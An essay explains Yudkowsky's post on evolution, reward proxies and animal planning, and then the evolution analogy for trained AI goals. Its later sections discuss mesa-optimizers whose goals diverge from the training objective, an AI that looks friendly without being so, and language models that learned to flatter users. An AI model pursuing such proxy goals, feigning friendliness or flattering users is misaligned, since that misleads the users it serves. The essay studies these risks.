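# "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism": evolution as an analogy for learned goals

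## The 2007 post and the ideas it assumes

"Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" is a short essay about why animals do not aim at leaving descendants, even though natural selection shapes them according to how many they leave. It argues that a brain cannot wait months to find out whether a meal led to offspring, and almost no brain can predict this beforehand. Selection therefore produced brains that learn from a more immediate event, such as the arrival of calories, and never represent reproduction as a goal.

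Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay on 13 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote for the blog almost daily. Bensinger explains in *Original Sequences* that about half of the essays Yudkowsky wrote there and on its successor, LessWrong, between 2006 and 2009 became part of themed series called "sequences". In November 2007 he published more than a dozen posts on that month's theme, evolution.

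This post has always been a minor one in the group. Bensinger's list of the original evolution series omits it, as does the evolution part of the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, whose twelve essays appear in Read the Sequences' *The Simple Math of Evolution*. The book does include two posts from 11 November, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" and "Evolutionary Psychology", the second of which this post directly follows up. It also includes *Thou Art Godshatter*, which appeared about eighteen hours after this post. (LessWrong's archive dates both to 13 November, but in *Thou Art Godshatter* Yudkowsky refers to what he discussed "yesterday", presumably going by American time.) On LessWrong, this post has about a quarter of the votes of its famous successor. But the successor depends on it, because Yudkowsky there treats as settled that a brain able to reason its way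 to reproduction is hard to build, a point he argues for in this post.

### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which gene variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. It requires no foresight, and it is slow. If carriers of a variant leave 3% more offspring than everyone else, and each offspring copies a single parent, as in the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.03 per generation. A variant that starts in one individual out of ten thousand then takes about 470 generations to reach 99% of the population, or close to 12,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Many helpful variants die out by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky opens the post with a similar estimate of hundreds of generations for a simple beneficial mutation to spread through a gene pool, and thousands or even millions for complex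 machinery with interdependent parts.

Counting an animal's own offspring misses part of the effect, because relatives carry copies of the same variants. Biologists therefore use inclusive genetic fitness, which measures success in passing on one's gene variants both through one's own offspring and through relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the central result into a short inequality in 1964. Selection favours a variant that makes its carrier help a relative when

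*rb > c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. For full siblings *r* is one half. A variant that costs its carrier one child can still spread if a sister raises more than two extra children as a result.

Relatedness depends on the genes that vary within a breeding population, though it is easily confused with the share of DNA that two creatures have in common. A sister is one-half related because if one sibling carries a variant that differs between people, the other has a 50% chance of carrying it too. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that a chimpanzee has 95% of a person's genes and that this is irrelevant to relatedness.

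From here on, "fitness" without a qualifier means inclusive genetic fitness. Biologists calculate this quantity, but for nearly all of the history of life no creature had a concept of it.

### Adaptation-executers

Yudkowsky's "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" is about the gap between what selection favours and what an organism aims at. He took its central idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. An organism executes it by having the trait and letting it operate, whether or not it still helps the organism reproduce.

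Yudkowsky's example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, so people who liked sweet and fatty food left more descendants, and the preference spread. That history caused the taste bud to exist. The taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to brain circuitry that makes its owner want more of whatever resembles the food just eaten. Neither the sensor nor the circuitry refers to descendants. In a rich country today the same mechanism leads people to overeat, which can lower their chances of reproducing. Yudkowsky remarks that someone deliberately trying to maximize fitness would not eat a cookie unless starving.

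The two descriptions make different predictions. If taste tracked fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Instead, their tastes remain suited to the ancestral environment, because a few generations of abundance are far too short a time for selection to change them.

A commenter under that post thought the contrast was confused. The commenter argued that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executes instructions, yet people correctly describe it as trying to reach good positions. On this view, executing adaptations is *how* organisms maximize their expected fitness, and an organism in a strange environment is a maximizer with bad expectations. Others replied that Deep Blue scores each position it considers and uses those scores to choose its moves, whereas animals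 do no such calculation with offspring. They added that the claim that organisms maximize expected fitness is compatible with any behaviour if it is broad enough to cover people who choose to have no children, and false if it means that organisms explicitly aim at fitness.

The replies seem right about the aims of individual organisms, but the objector has a point about method. Biologists successfully predict much animal behaviour by asking what would have maximized fitness in the environment where the animal evolved. These predictions hold while the environment stays the same. Once it changes, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about, predicting behaviour requires knowing what the organism's machinery responds to.

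Tooby and Cosmides also made the stronger claim that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. But in *Thou Art Godshatter* Yudkowsky grants that a creature with this goal could exist in principle, so he has to explain its absence by what selection can easily produce.

### Reward and proxies

Natural selection repeatedly produced reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky describes as "repeating policies similar to policies previously rewarded". A policy is a way of acting in some kind of situation. The reward signal is the event or number that strengthens recent behaviour. For an animal that has just eaten, it might be the detection of calories.

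A textbook version of the idea fits on one line. Let *V* be the strength of an animal's liking for a certain taste, and let *r* now stand for the reward after a meal. After each meal the liking changes by

*V ← V + α(r − V)*

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. With *α* at 0.2, a starting liking of 0 and a reward of 1 each time, the liking goes to 0.2 after one meal, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. If the food stops delivering calories, *r* drops to 0 and the liking fades again. But suppose the food goes on delivering calories and calories stop helping the animal to reproduce. Then *r* has not changed, and neither does the liking. Reproduction appears nowhere in the formula.

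Calories serve here as a proxy, meaning something that usually, but not always, accompanies the outcome being selected for. A proxy is useful because it arrives sooner than the outcome and is easier to detect. But when the two no longer occur together, the animal keeps learning from the proxy rather than the outcome.

Later writers compare selection with gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts all of a neural network's parameters in the direction that improves its score on the training objective. The trained network may not have a goal of its own, and if it does, that goal may differ from the objective.

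### What the title means

Yudkowsky's title names two ways of responding to consequences. "Protein reinforcement" is the learning from reward that happens during a lifetime in brains, which he calls "protein computers". "DNA consequentialism" is the way selection on the gene pool responds to a trait's real, distant results, through every step from the trait to the births, without anything representing those steps. For example, a squirrel's genes can reflect the link between autumn nuts and spring offspring, although no squirrel could think of it.

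It is reasonable to speak of evolution as learning if the learner is the population and not the DNA molecule. The make-up of a gene pool depends on which earlier organisms reproduced, so a biologist can infer facts about past environments from it. One reader mocked the suggestion that DNA "learns" truths that baffle a brain, observing that a dropped brick obeys the physics of curved spacetime perfectly and no one makes bricks professors of physics. The comparison fits a single molecule of DNA, which knows nothing, but it doesn't fit a population, because a brick falls the same way whatever happened to earlier bricks.

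Selection and reinforcement, the two processes in the title, both work by trial and error, and both make changes only after a result. The result that matters for selection is the number of descendants, however long they take to appear and however indirect the causes, while reinforcement in a brain depends on whatever its sensors can detect within seconds or hours.

### "Consequentialist"

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to describe a way of choosing what to do. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many entries on AI, defines consequentialist reasoning as reasoning that "selects policies on the basis of their predicted consequences". A person who wants to eat can imagine a spear, predict what would happen if they threw it at an animal, and so decide to make one. A mouse cannot do this, and the entry attributes humans' greater power to this difference. Yudkowsky's use of the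 word has no moral content, unlike its use in moral philosophy, where Elizabeth Anscombe introduced it in 1958 and it refers to the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right.

This use of "consequentialist" confuses newcomers. In 2021, after Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a long dialogue on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, someone asked in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum where the meaning came from. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had probably coined it, and thought it drew an analogy between the doctrine that one *should* base actions on consequences and the fact that some minds *do*. The earliest use the commenter could find was in "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism", where Yudkowsky describes "consequentialist reasoning" as "backward chaining from goal to action" while discussing a puzzle that chimpanzees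 can solve. This is one person's tentative answer, and an earlier use may well exist. The idea is older than the label. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were writing programs that did "means-ends analysis" in the late 1950s.

By Arbital's definition, selection is not a consequentialist, because it predicts nothing. Yudkowsky seems to have been aware of this difficulty, since he writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that selection only "sort-of reasons consequentially". By 2021 he was using the word more widely. Ngo asked whether a system could produce plans without being consequentialist about which plans it produced, and Yudkowsky replied that the term applies to the work and not to the system that does it. Any plan that leads to a chosen outcome counts, even if a device with no cognition produced it. Selection fits this wider meaning better, but the 2007 argument requires the narrow one because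 it depends on what brains can and cannot predict.

### A summary that misleads

Many later readers met the post through a summary. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, reintroduced the post with a few sentences from the LessWrong wiki. The summary ends by saying that DNA learns through actual consequences "but protein brains can simply imagine the consequences".

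That is close to the reverse of what Yudkowsky argued. He wrote that no nonhuman brain can even connect chewing and swallowing to reproductive success. He brings up imagination mainly as something missing, since a brain that could accurately imagine the consequences of its actions would not need a sensor that waits for them to happen. The summary is also inconsistent, because one sentence earlier it limits these thoughts to humans. It omits reward, which is half of the title, and it doesn't explain why brains should pursue calories instead of offspring, because a brain that could imagine the consequences would not need a proxy.

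### AI in the post

The post mentions AI once, in a parenthesis. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can program can confirm that a program for mapping nut trees is easier to build than an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. He uses this to support his claim that small mutations in animals tend to build up narrow skills rather than all-purpose learning. One early commenter found the post ominous for AI and wondered whether machines made by creatures with such blindly acquired desires would be blind too, but that worry is about the makers rather than about training.

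Yudkowsky later applied the point to training. In the 2021 dialogue, he warned that gradient descent might not produce a system that cares only about what its designers trained it on, "just like natural selection on inclusive genetic fitness doesn't get you explicit fitness optimizers".

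## How selection builds brains that pursue proxies

Yudkowsky gives the example of a squirrel that needs to know where the nut trees are. Selection cannot supply that knowledge, because a nut tree dies long before a gene variant could spread through the population. The squirrel has a brain because it has to learn where the trees are within its own lifetime.

Brains learn fast, but before humans, each kind of brain learned only in a few narrow areas. Squirrels learn where nut trees are, but they never learn to build gliders. Flying squirrels slowly acquired gliding membranes through selection, which can act on any trait that affects the number of descendants. Yudkowsky dislikes calling such brains "limited" because the word wrongly suggests a general learner with a restriction added.

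### Why offspring make a poor reward

A nut eaten in autumn can lead to a litter months later. A male squirrel digests the nut, burns some of its calories, stores the rest as fat, lives off the fat through the winter, mates, and fathers young that each carry half of his genes. If squirrels that eat more nuts in autumn leave more young, whatever inclines them to eat more spreads.

Yudkowsky argues that animals don't learn directly from how well they reproduce because it would take too long, since they would have to wait for the offspring before learning anything. If they did learn this way, a squirrel could come to like foods according to how many young followed, and a bird could adjust its wingbeats according to how many eggs it laid. Such an animal would go off candy once candy stopped helping it to reproduce.

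Feedback from reproduction is sparse as well as delayed. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines a business owner who makes billions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. Learning from such feedback is possible but takes an enormous number of attempts. Branwen's example is a program that learned the video game Pong by treating every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. It therefore penalized good moves in lost games, and these errors averaged out only over many games. The program needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent, whereas a squirrel has only a handful of litters to learn from.

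Learning from a quick proxy avoids both problems. For food, Yudkowsky gives an admittedly oversimplified list of three parts: a way of grouping similar tastes, a sensor in the gut for calories or indigestion, and a process in the brain that strengthens the urge to eat foods that taste like the last good one. A bird likewise only has to register which wing movements make it lurch, and needs no model of airflow. One commenter suggested that the arrangement keeps turning up because, once an animal has the learning machinery, a mutation only has to connect a new input to it.

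The genes determine that calories are rewarding and chewiness is not, while the brain learns which local foods contain calories. The connection between calories and reproduction appears only in the wiring, as what Yudkowsky calls "the implicit belief that calories lead to reproduction".

### What a gene pool stores

The commenter who compared DNA to a falling brick was attacking this kind of language. What the gene pool has and the brick lacks is a set of frequencies that past results have changed. Suppose 20% of squirrels carry a variant that makes calories rewarding, and carriers leave 1.5 times as many young as the rest. In the simplest model, the variant's frequency in the next generation is

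*p′ = pw / w̄*

where *p* is its present frequency, *w* is the carriers' fitness and *w̄* is the average fitness of the population. That gives 0.2 × 1.5 / 1.1, or about 27%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has the same form. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, and then sees evidence 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, should raise the chance to 27%. Branwen credits the statistician Cosma Shalizi with pointing out this match, in which a variant's frequency corresponds to a probability and a difference in fitness to a piece of evidence.

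If fatty nuts had been poisonous, selection would have wired squirrels differently. This inherited wiring also affects what squirrels do in new situations, so a squirrel born this spring stores fat for a winter it has never seen.

Still, "belief" is too strong a word. The gene pool reflects the fact that squirrels with this wiring left more young, but not why they did. The wiring would look the same if calories helped by improving a mother's milk rather than by building winter fat. So when circumstances change, a squirrel has no stored reason to check against the new facts.

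### When the proxy comes apart

A hypothetical squirrel eats 4,000 meals over 200 days, divided evenly among ten foods, and then has one litter of three. If litter size is its reward, it has a single number with which to judge all 4,000 meals, and weather, hawks and its choice of mate also affected that number. A learning rule that gives every meal equal credit will raise the squirrel's liking for acorns and for bark by the same amount.

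If calories are the reward, the squirrel gets 4,000 readings, 400 for each food, each arriving soon after the meal. Under the textbook learning rule with *α* at 0.2, five days of eating bring its liking for acorns most of the way to the value of the reward.

Now suppose that if the animal eats *x* kilocalories a day, it can expect to have 3 − ((*x* − 100)/50)² young and its daily reward is *x*/100.

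| Kilocalories a day | Reward | Expected young |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 1.56 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 2.84 |
| 160 | 1.6 | 1.56 |

A squirrel's ancestors lived in a forest where none of them ever found more than 80 kilocalories of food a day. Within that range, more food always meant more young, so the calorie reward ranked any two diets correctly. A reward that levelled off at 100 kilocalories would have been better, but it would have produced identical behaviour in that forest, so selection could not favour it. When people later hang up bird feeders, the squirrel eats 160 kilocalories a day. It can now expect as few young as a squirrel that is close to starving, but its reward is four times as large and nothing inside it signals a problem.

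Yudkowsky gives three ways this could happen in reality: calories may become harmful, sexual pleasure may stop accompanying reproduction, or marketers may "intelligently reverse-engineer reward signals". The marketers seem the worst of the three. A changing climate might weaken a proxy by accident, but a company that tests a hundred recipes and keeps the best seller is searching for whatever triggers the reward most strongly, and it has no reason to preserve the benefit that used to come with the reward.

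### The best reward need not be fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the idea a formal version. They take a learner, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function *F* that scores a whole life. Each candidate reward function *r* produces a life history *h* as the learner adapts to its environment. The optimal reward function is the *r* that maximizes

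*E[F(h)]*

the average fitness of those lives over the range of environments. On this definition a reward function deserves selection because of the behaviour that an animal learns from it. It does not have to resemble fitness.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, split by barriers into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from life to life. Each time the agent eats, it gains one point of fitness and is free of hunger for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every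 combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The most direct reward function, which gave a positive reward for having eaten and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it made thirst unpleasant in itself. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent stayed hydrated but ate too seldom.

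This goes further than Yudkowsky's argument, because the agent in the simulation gains a point of fitness as soon as it eats, yet a reward tied to that point alone still does worse than one that also penalises thirst. Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour for the reward based only on eating, but the agent's life is finite, and with a penalty for thirst it learns something at every visit to the water. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. However, Singh and colleagues found the best rewards by trying every candidate, so the simulation doesn't show that mutation and selection would reach them.

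The result also supports the division of labour between genes and brain. The reward function came to reward finding water, which is equally useful in every life, but each agent had to learn where the water was, because that varies.

### Animals that plan

Accurate foresight would make such rewards unnecessary, and Yudkowsky concedes that some foresight exists outside our species. He cites an experiment that Döhl reported in 1970. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key to that box in a second transparent box, and continues until there are five. A parallel series of five boxes leads to nothing. The chimpanzee must then choose between two keys, one for each series, by working out which leads to the food. Chimpanzees can learn to do this, but Yudkowsky knows of no non-primate that can.

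Primates may find this kind of planning harder than the experiment suggests. Völter and Call (2014), in *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task*, reviewed experiments in which primates solved mazes or touched symbols in a fixed order, and concluded that even after long training there was evidence of planning only one step ahead. In one of those experiments, by Rensch and Döhl, a young chimpanzee called Julia matched inexperienced biology students at solving mazes, but only after 2,215 trials. In Völter and Call's own test, twelve apes with no special training had to steer a reward down through a maze with traps. The younger apes planned up to two steps ahead, about as far as five-year-old children.

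The claim about non-primates has not held up. A commenter on the post objected to it, citing whales and dolphins, octopuses, and the crow family, and there is now good evidence for crows. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave wild-caught crows a task in which, for example, a bird had to use a stick to pull a stone out of a tube and then drop the stone on a platform to release meat. A wooden screen hid each stage from the others, and another compartment held a useless tool as a distraction. Of eleven crows that began with this version, four reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 with few errors, and four more did so within 43 trials. Four of eight birds also succeeded in a harder experiment, where they had to keep track of which device held the food because on some trials the right move was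 to skip the intermediate tool.

The hidden stages matter because an animal can get through a sequence without planning it. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes pigeons that learned in separate sessions to push a box and to climb on a box and peck a target, and then combined the two behaviors. The same doubt applies to a feat that sounds closer to Döhl's. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten cockatoos a food box with five interlocking locks. One opened it with no demonstration, and five others did so after watching another bird or being introduced to the locks gradually. They succeeded by exploring persistently, one lock at a time, which is different from choosing the right key in advance. Failures are also hard to interpret. Martin-Ordas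 (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that even human adults struggled to select both of the tools they needed before using either.

Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about non-primates, but little in his argument depends on it. The crows planned a few moves toward meat that they would eat within minutes. Western scrub-jays look further ahead. According to the review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, they store food in places where they are unlikely to find any the next morning. But they are planning for only one night, and their goal is still food. To pursue fitness instead of the proxies, an animal would have to connect food with offspring months away, and these experiments show nothing close to that.

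### Why the proxies survived human planning

Humans can make that connection. Once brains could reason about distant consequences, they could in principle have wanted only fitness and treated food and sex as means to it. Yudkowsky discusses why they didn't in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

Yudkowsky argues that, contrary to what some readers think, such a creature wouldn't starve without a separate urge to eat. It would eat because it values reproduction and knows that starving prevents it. Likewise, it would explore without a separate curiosity drive if it knew that exploring tends to be useful. A human engineer would probably have chosen this design, replacing each old reward with a statement such as "fatty foods usually improve fitness" and letting the creature reason from there.

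Selection cannot rebuild a whole system at once. Reward learning was millions of years old when human ancestors began to reason across many domains, and the new ability developed on top of it. These ancestors planned how to get what already rewarded them, which Yudkowsky calls "a relatively simple hack" compared with building a fitness-maximizer from scratch. A fitness-maximizer would also have worked badly at first. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and an ancestor who tried to maximize fitness without understanding alliances, courtship or kinship would have done worse than one who simply enjoyed food, sex and the company of friends.

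This account is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky offers no direct evidence for the order of events, but it fits how people behave. Planning has also made the proxies less reliable. A squirrel can only eat what it comes across, while a person can work out how to get the reward without the outcome it used to accompany, as people do when they use contraception.

It is less clear that human planners pursue the rewards themselves. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that a reward signal is only evidence about how valuable something is, much as the light on a retina is evidence about distance. People can therefore correct for it, as when someone reads that a donut has 600 calories and wants it less. On either account, though, a bad enough proxy produces bad values. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning fails if the signal consistently misleads, and gives the example of a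 mind whose real target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar.

### Means treated as ends

A brain that finds calories rewarding treats getting them as an end, although selection favoured it only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do when an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. A system that concludes the person enjoys vegetables has confused reward, which is what a state is worth in itself, with value, which includes what the state leads to later.

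Their model has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability *ε*. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

With *M* at 1,000 and *ε* at 1%, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 50 instead of −1. An agent then gets about 10.3 per step in learned reward if it keeps going round, and 50 per step if it stays at the stepping stone. An agent that maximizes learned reward therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

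The theorem covers any learned reward that mixes true reward with value, (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*, where *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value and *β* is the weight on value. However small *β* is, if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough, the agent that maximizes the mixture does as badly as possible. Marklund and colleagues proved this only for the three-state model. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the rewarding states only rarely but can return freely to a state that is useful but unrewarding. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

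Singh and colleagues' best reward function also rewarded a means as if it were an end, since water earned no fitness, and it worked very well. But they scored every candidate by the fitness it led to, which eliminated the ones that made drinking too attractive. The reward learning that Marklund and colleagues describe includes no such check. The squirrel's taste for calories did go through one, over a great many generations, but only in forests where food was scarce. Because a squirrel eats far more often than it has litters, even a small error in that taste could greatly reduce its fitness at a well-stocked feeder.

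## Evolution as evidence about the goals of trained AI

The argument compares natural selection to the training process, fitness to the training objective, and human desires to whatever goals the trained system ends up with. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship and who use contraception. By analogy, a company could train an AI on one score and get a system with a different goal, one that happened to go along with a high score during training.

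Three texts published after the 2007 post drew this conclusion, with very different degrees of confidence.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for the mapping in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, for example over plans, then gradient descent is the "base optimizer" and the network is a "mesa-optimizer" with its own objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's. Humans have an objective in this sense because they plan, while plants have none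 because they only follow heuristics that selection has built into them.

In symbols, if the network plans perfectly for its own objective, training picks the parameters

*θ′ = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]*, where *π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]*

Here *π_θ* is the behaviour of a network with parameters *θ*, *O_base* is the training objective and *O_mesa* is the network's own objective. Training scores only the network's behaviour, so two networks with different goals get the same score if they behave alike in training.

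Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will do equally well until someone puts them in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. More informative training data might not help. In another example from the paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes with the light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light, but an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can.

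The 2007 post attributed proxies to delay, since offspring arrive too late for an animal to learn from them. Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies reduce the amount of reasoning needed, even for a creature that can think about the distant future. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain makes that reasoning unnecessary. They expect this benefit to be larger in complex environments, which also contain more proxies to choose from. The same pressure could therefore apply to an AI with limited time to compute.

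A footnote calls evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

### From a possibility to a forecast

Yudkowsky (2022) relied on the evolution analogy much more heavily in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 16 concerns the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors in training. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function doesn't give it a representation of that function that it keeps pursuing in new environments. His evidence is that humans don't explicitly pursue fitness. In MIRI's revised copy of the essay, he writes that this "is what happened in the only case we know about". He also sees theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again.

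One of these is in item 21. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, which it penalizes. It does not penalize a goal that agrees with the objective on every training case, however badly that goal would do elsewhere. Yudkowsky therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do, as human abilities carried over to Moon landings while human desires drifted away from fitness.

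In item 15, he says that people kept serving fitness fairly well through the invention of farming and stopped much later, during a short burst of technology that included contraception. In the 2007 post, a proxy fails because the world changes around the animal, but here the animal's own intelligence changes the world. Good behaviour during most of an AI's development would therefore be weak evidence that it will continue to behave well.

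Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement, returns to the squirrel and the taste bud and explains them much as Yudkowsky's 2007 posts did, by pointing out that animals had to eat long before any of them could plan. Yudkowsky and Soares add a comparison of AI developers to natural selection, rather than to an engineer who designs a machine part by part.

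Yudkowsky and Soares also cite existing language models, which training often reinforced for flattering users. They think the models acquired something like a basic urge to flatter, which persists even when the user is at risk of psychosis. The parallel with evolution is looser than it looks, because if the people rating the answers rewarded flattery, the models learned what the objective rewarded, and the fault lies in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues would call that a failure of *outer* alignment, the task of making the training objective match what the developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better point about ambiguity. As in the red door example, the training data fit two goals equally well, "be helpful" and "get the human to say you were helpful".

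Two claims are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that a process which selects for some result can produce a system whose goals differ from that result, and the example of humans is enough to establish it. The stronger claim is that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have different goals, and that the difference will be disastrous. A single example can't establish this, and the book's case for it doesn't depend on evolution alone. The chapter adds that some complications are hard to notice or fix, and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected on its goals or built further AIs. Most of the objections below concern how much evolution supports the stronger claim.

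### No ancestor had the concept

Selection can act only on differences between individuals, so it could have favoured a desire for fitness itself only if some of our ancestors had that desire. None did, because they could not form the idea of fitness from what they saw around them.

Hubinger and colleagues noticed this difference themselves and expressed it in terms of description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. Everything selection builds into a brain has to pass through "the information funnel of DNA". A desire for food takes little information to specify, because the senses already detect food and the genes only have to link the desire to those signals. Early humans couldn't observe DNA or how their actions affected their fitness, so their genes would have had to encode a model of both to give them a desire for fitness.

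Unlike natural selection, language model training can make use of the model's own concept of the intended goal. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong essay that criticizes the book, points out that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness. Models can also learn what their developers want, partly from documents written for that purpose, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

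Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. A model can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk, and they write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that "you don't have to become truly friendly to understand friendliness". Their critic agrees and adds that a model could memorize its constitution and still play the villains it has read about. But the critic thinks training can largely connect the concept to the model's motives. For example, models trained to deal with users in distress can recognize an irrational belief and gently steer the user away from it.

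That example is about behaviour, and the lamp and the button show why behaviour doesn't settle what a system wants. Modern people are also evidence for the reply, because they have learned the concept of fitness but hardly any of them have adopted it as their aim. Still, the objection removes much of the support item 16 draws from evolution. Selection could not have made people want fitness under the conditions in which it operated, so its failure to do so is poor evidence about a training process that can reward a system for acting on a concept it already has.

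### A much wider channel

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent can put far more information into a mind than natural selection could. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Their example of a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score.

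"Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" argues that gradient descent's greater capacity makes things worse in one respect, even though it could let developers instil more complicated goals. Human ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. Genes had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend was often to build one that was. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that looks like a good friend without being one.

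This is a plausible reason not to expect human kindness to appear in AI on its own, but it weakens the analogy. If human goals depended so much on the small size of the genome, they are weaker evidence about what gradient descent will produce, whether good or bad. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological comparisons, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. Their pessimism then depends mainly on the claim that AIs with many different goals would do well in the same training, which can be argued without evolution.

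Counting those goals is also not enough, because gradient descent favours some solutions over others. The authors accept that it favours simple ones, though less strongly than natural selection does. The outcome therefore depends on which of the goals that fit the training is easiest for gradient descent to find. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it will usually be a wrong one, because there are many more wrong goals than right ones and some of the wrong ones are bound to be very simple. Their argument is informal, and it would be weaker for a system that already has a compact concept of what its developers want.

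### Breeders choose what they select for

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI developers are more like dog breeders than like natural evolution, because they choose the text and rewards they train a model on, whereas nobody chose the environment in which humans evolved. It also argues that whether dogs maximize their fitness is the wrong test. Breeders wanted animals that get on with people, and they largely succeeded. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

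The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the same comparison in 2022. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Gradient descent also has an advantage over breeding, because a breeder has to wait for useful mutations.

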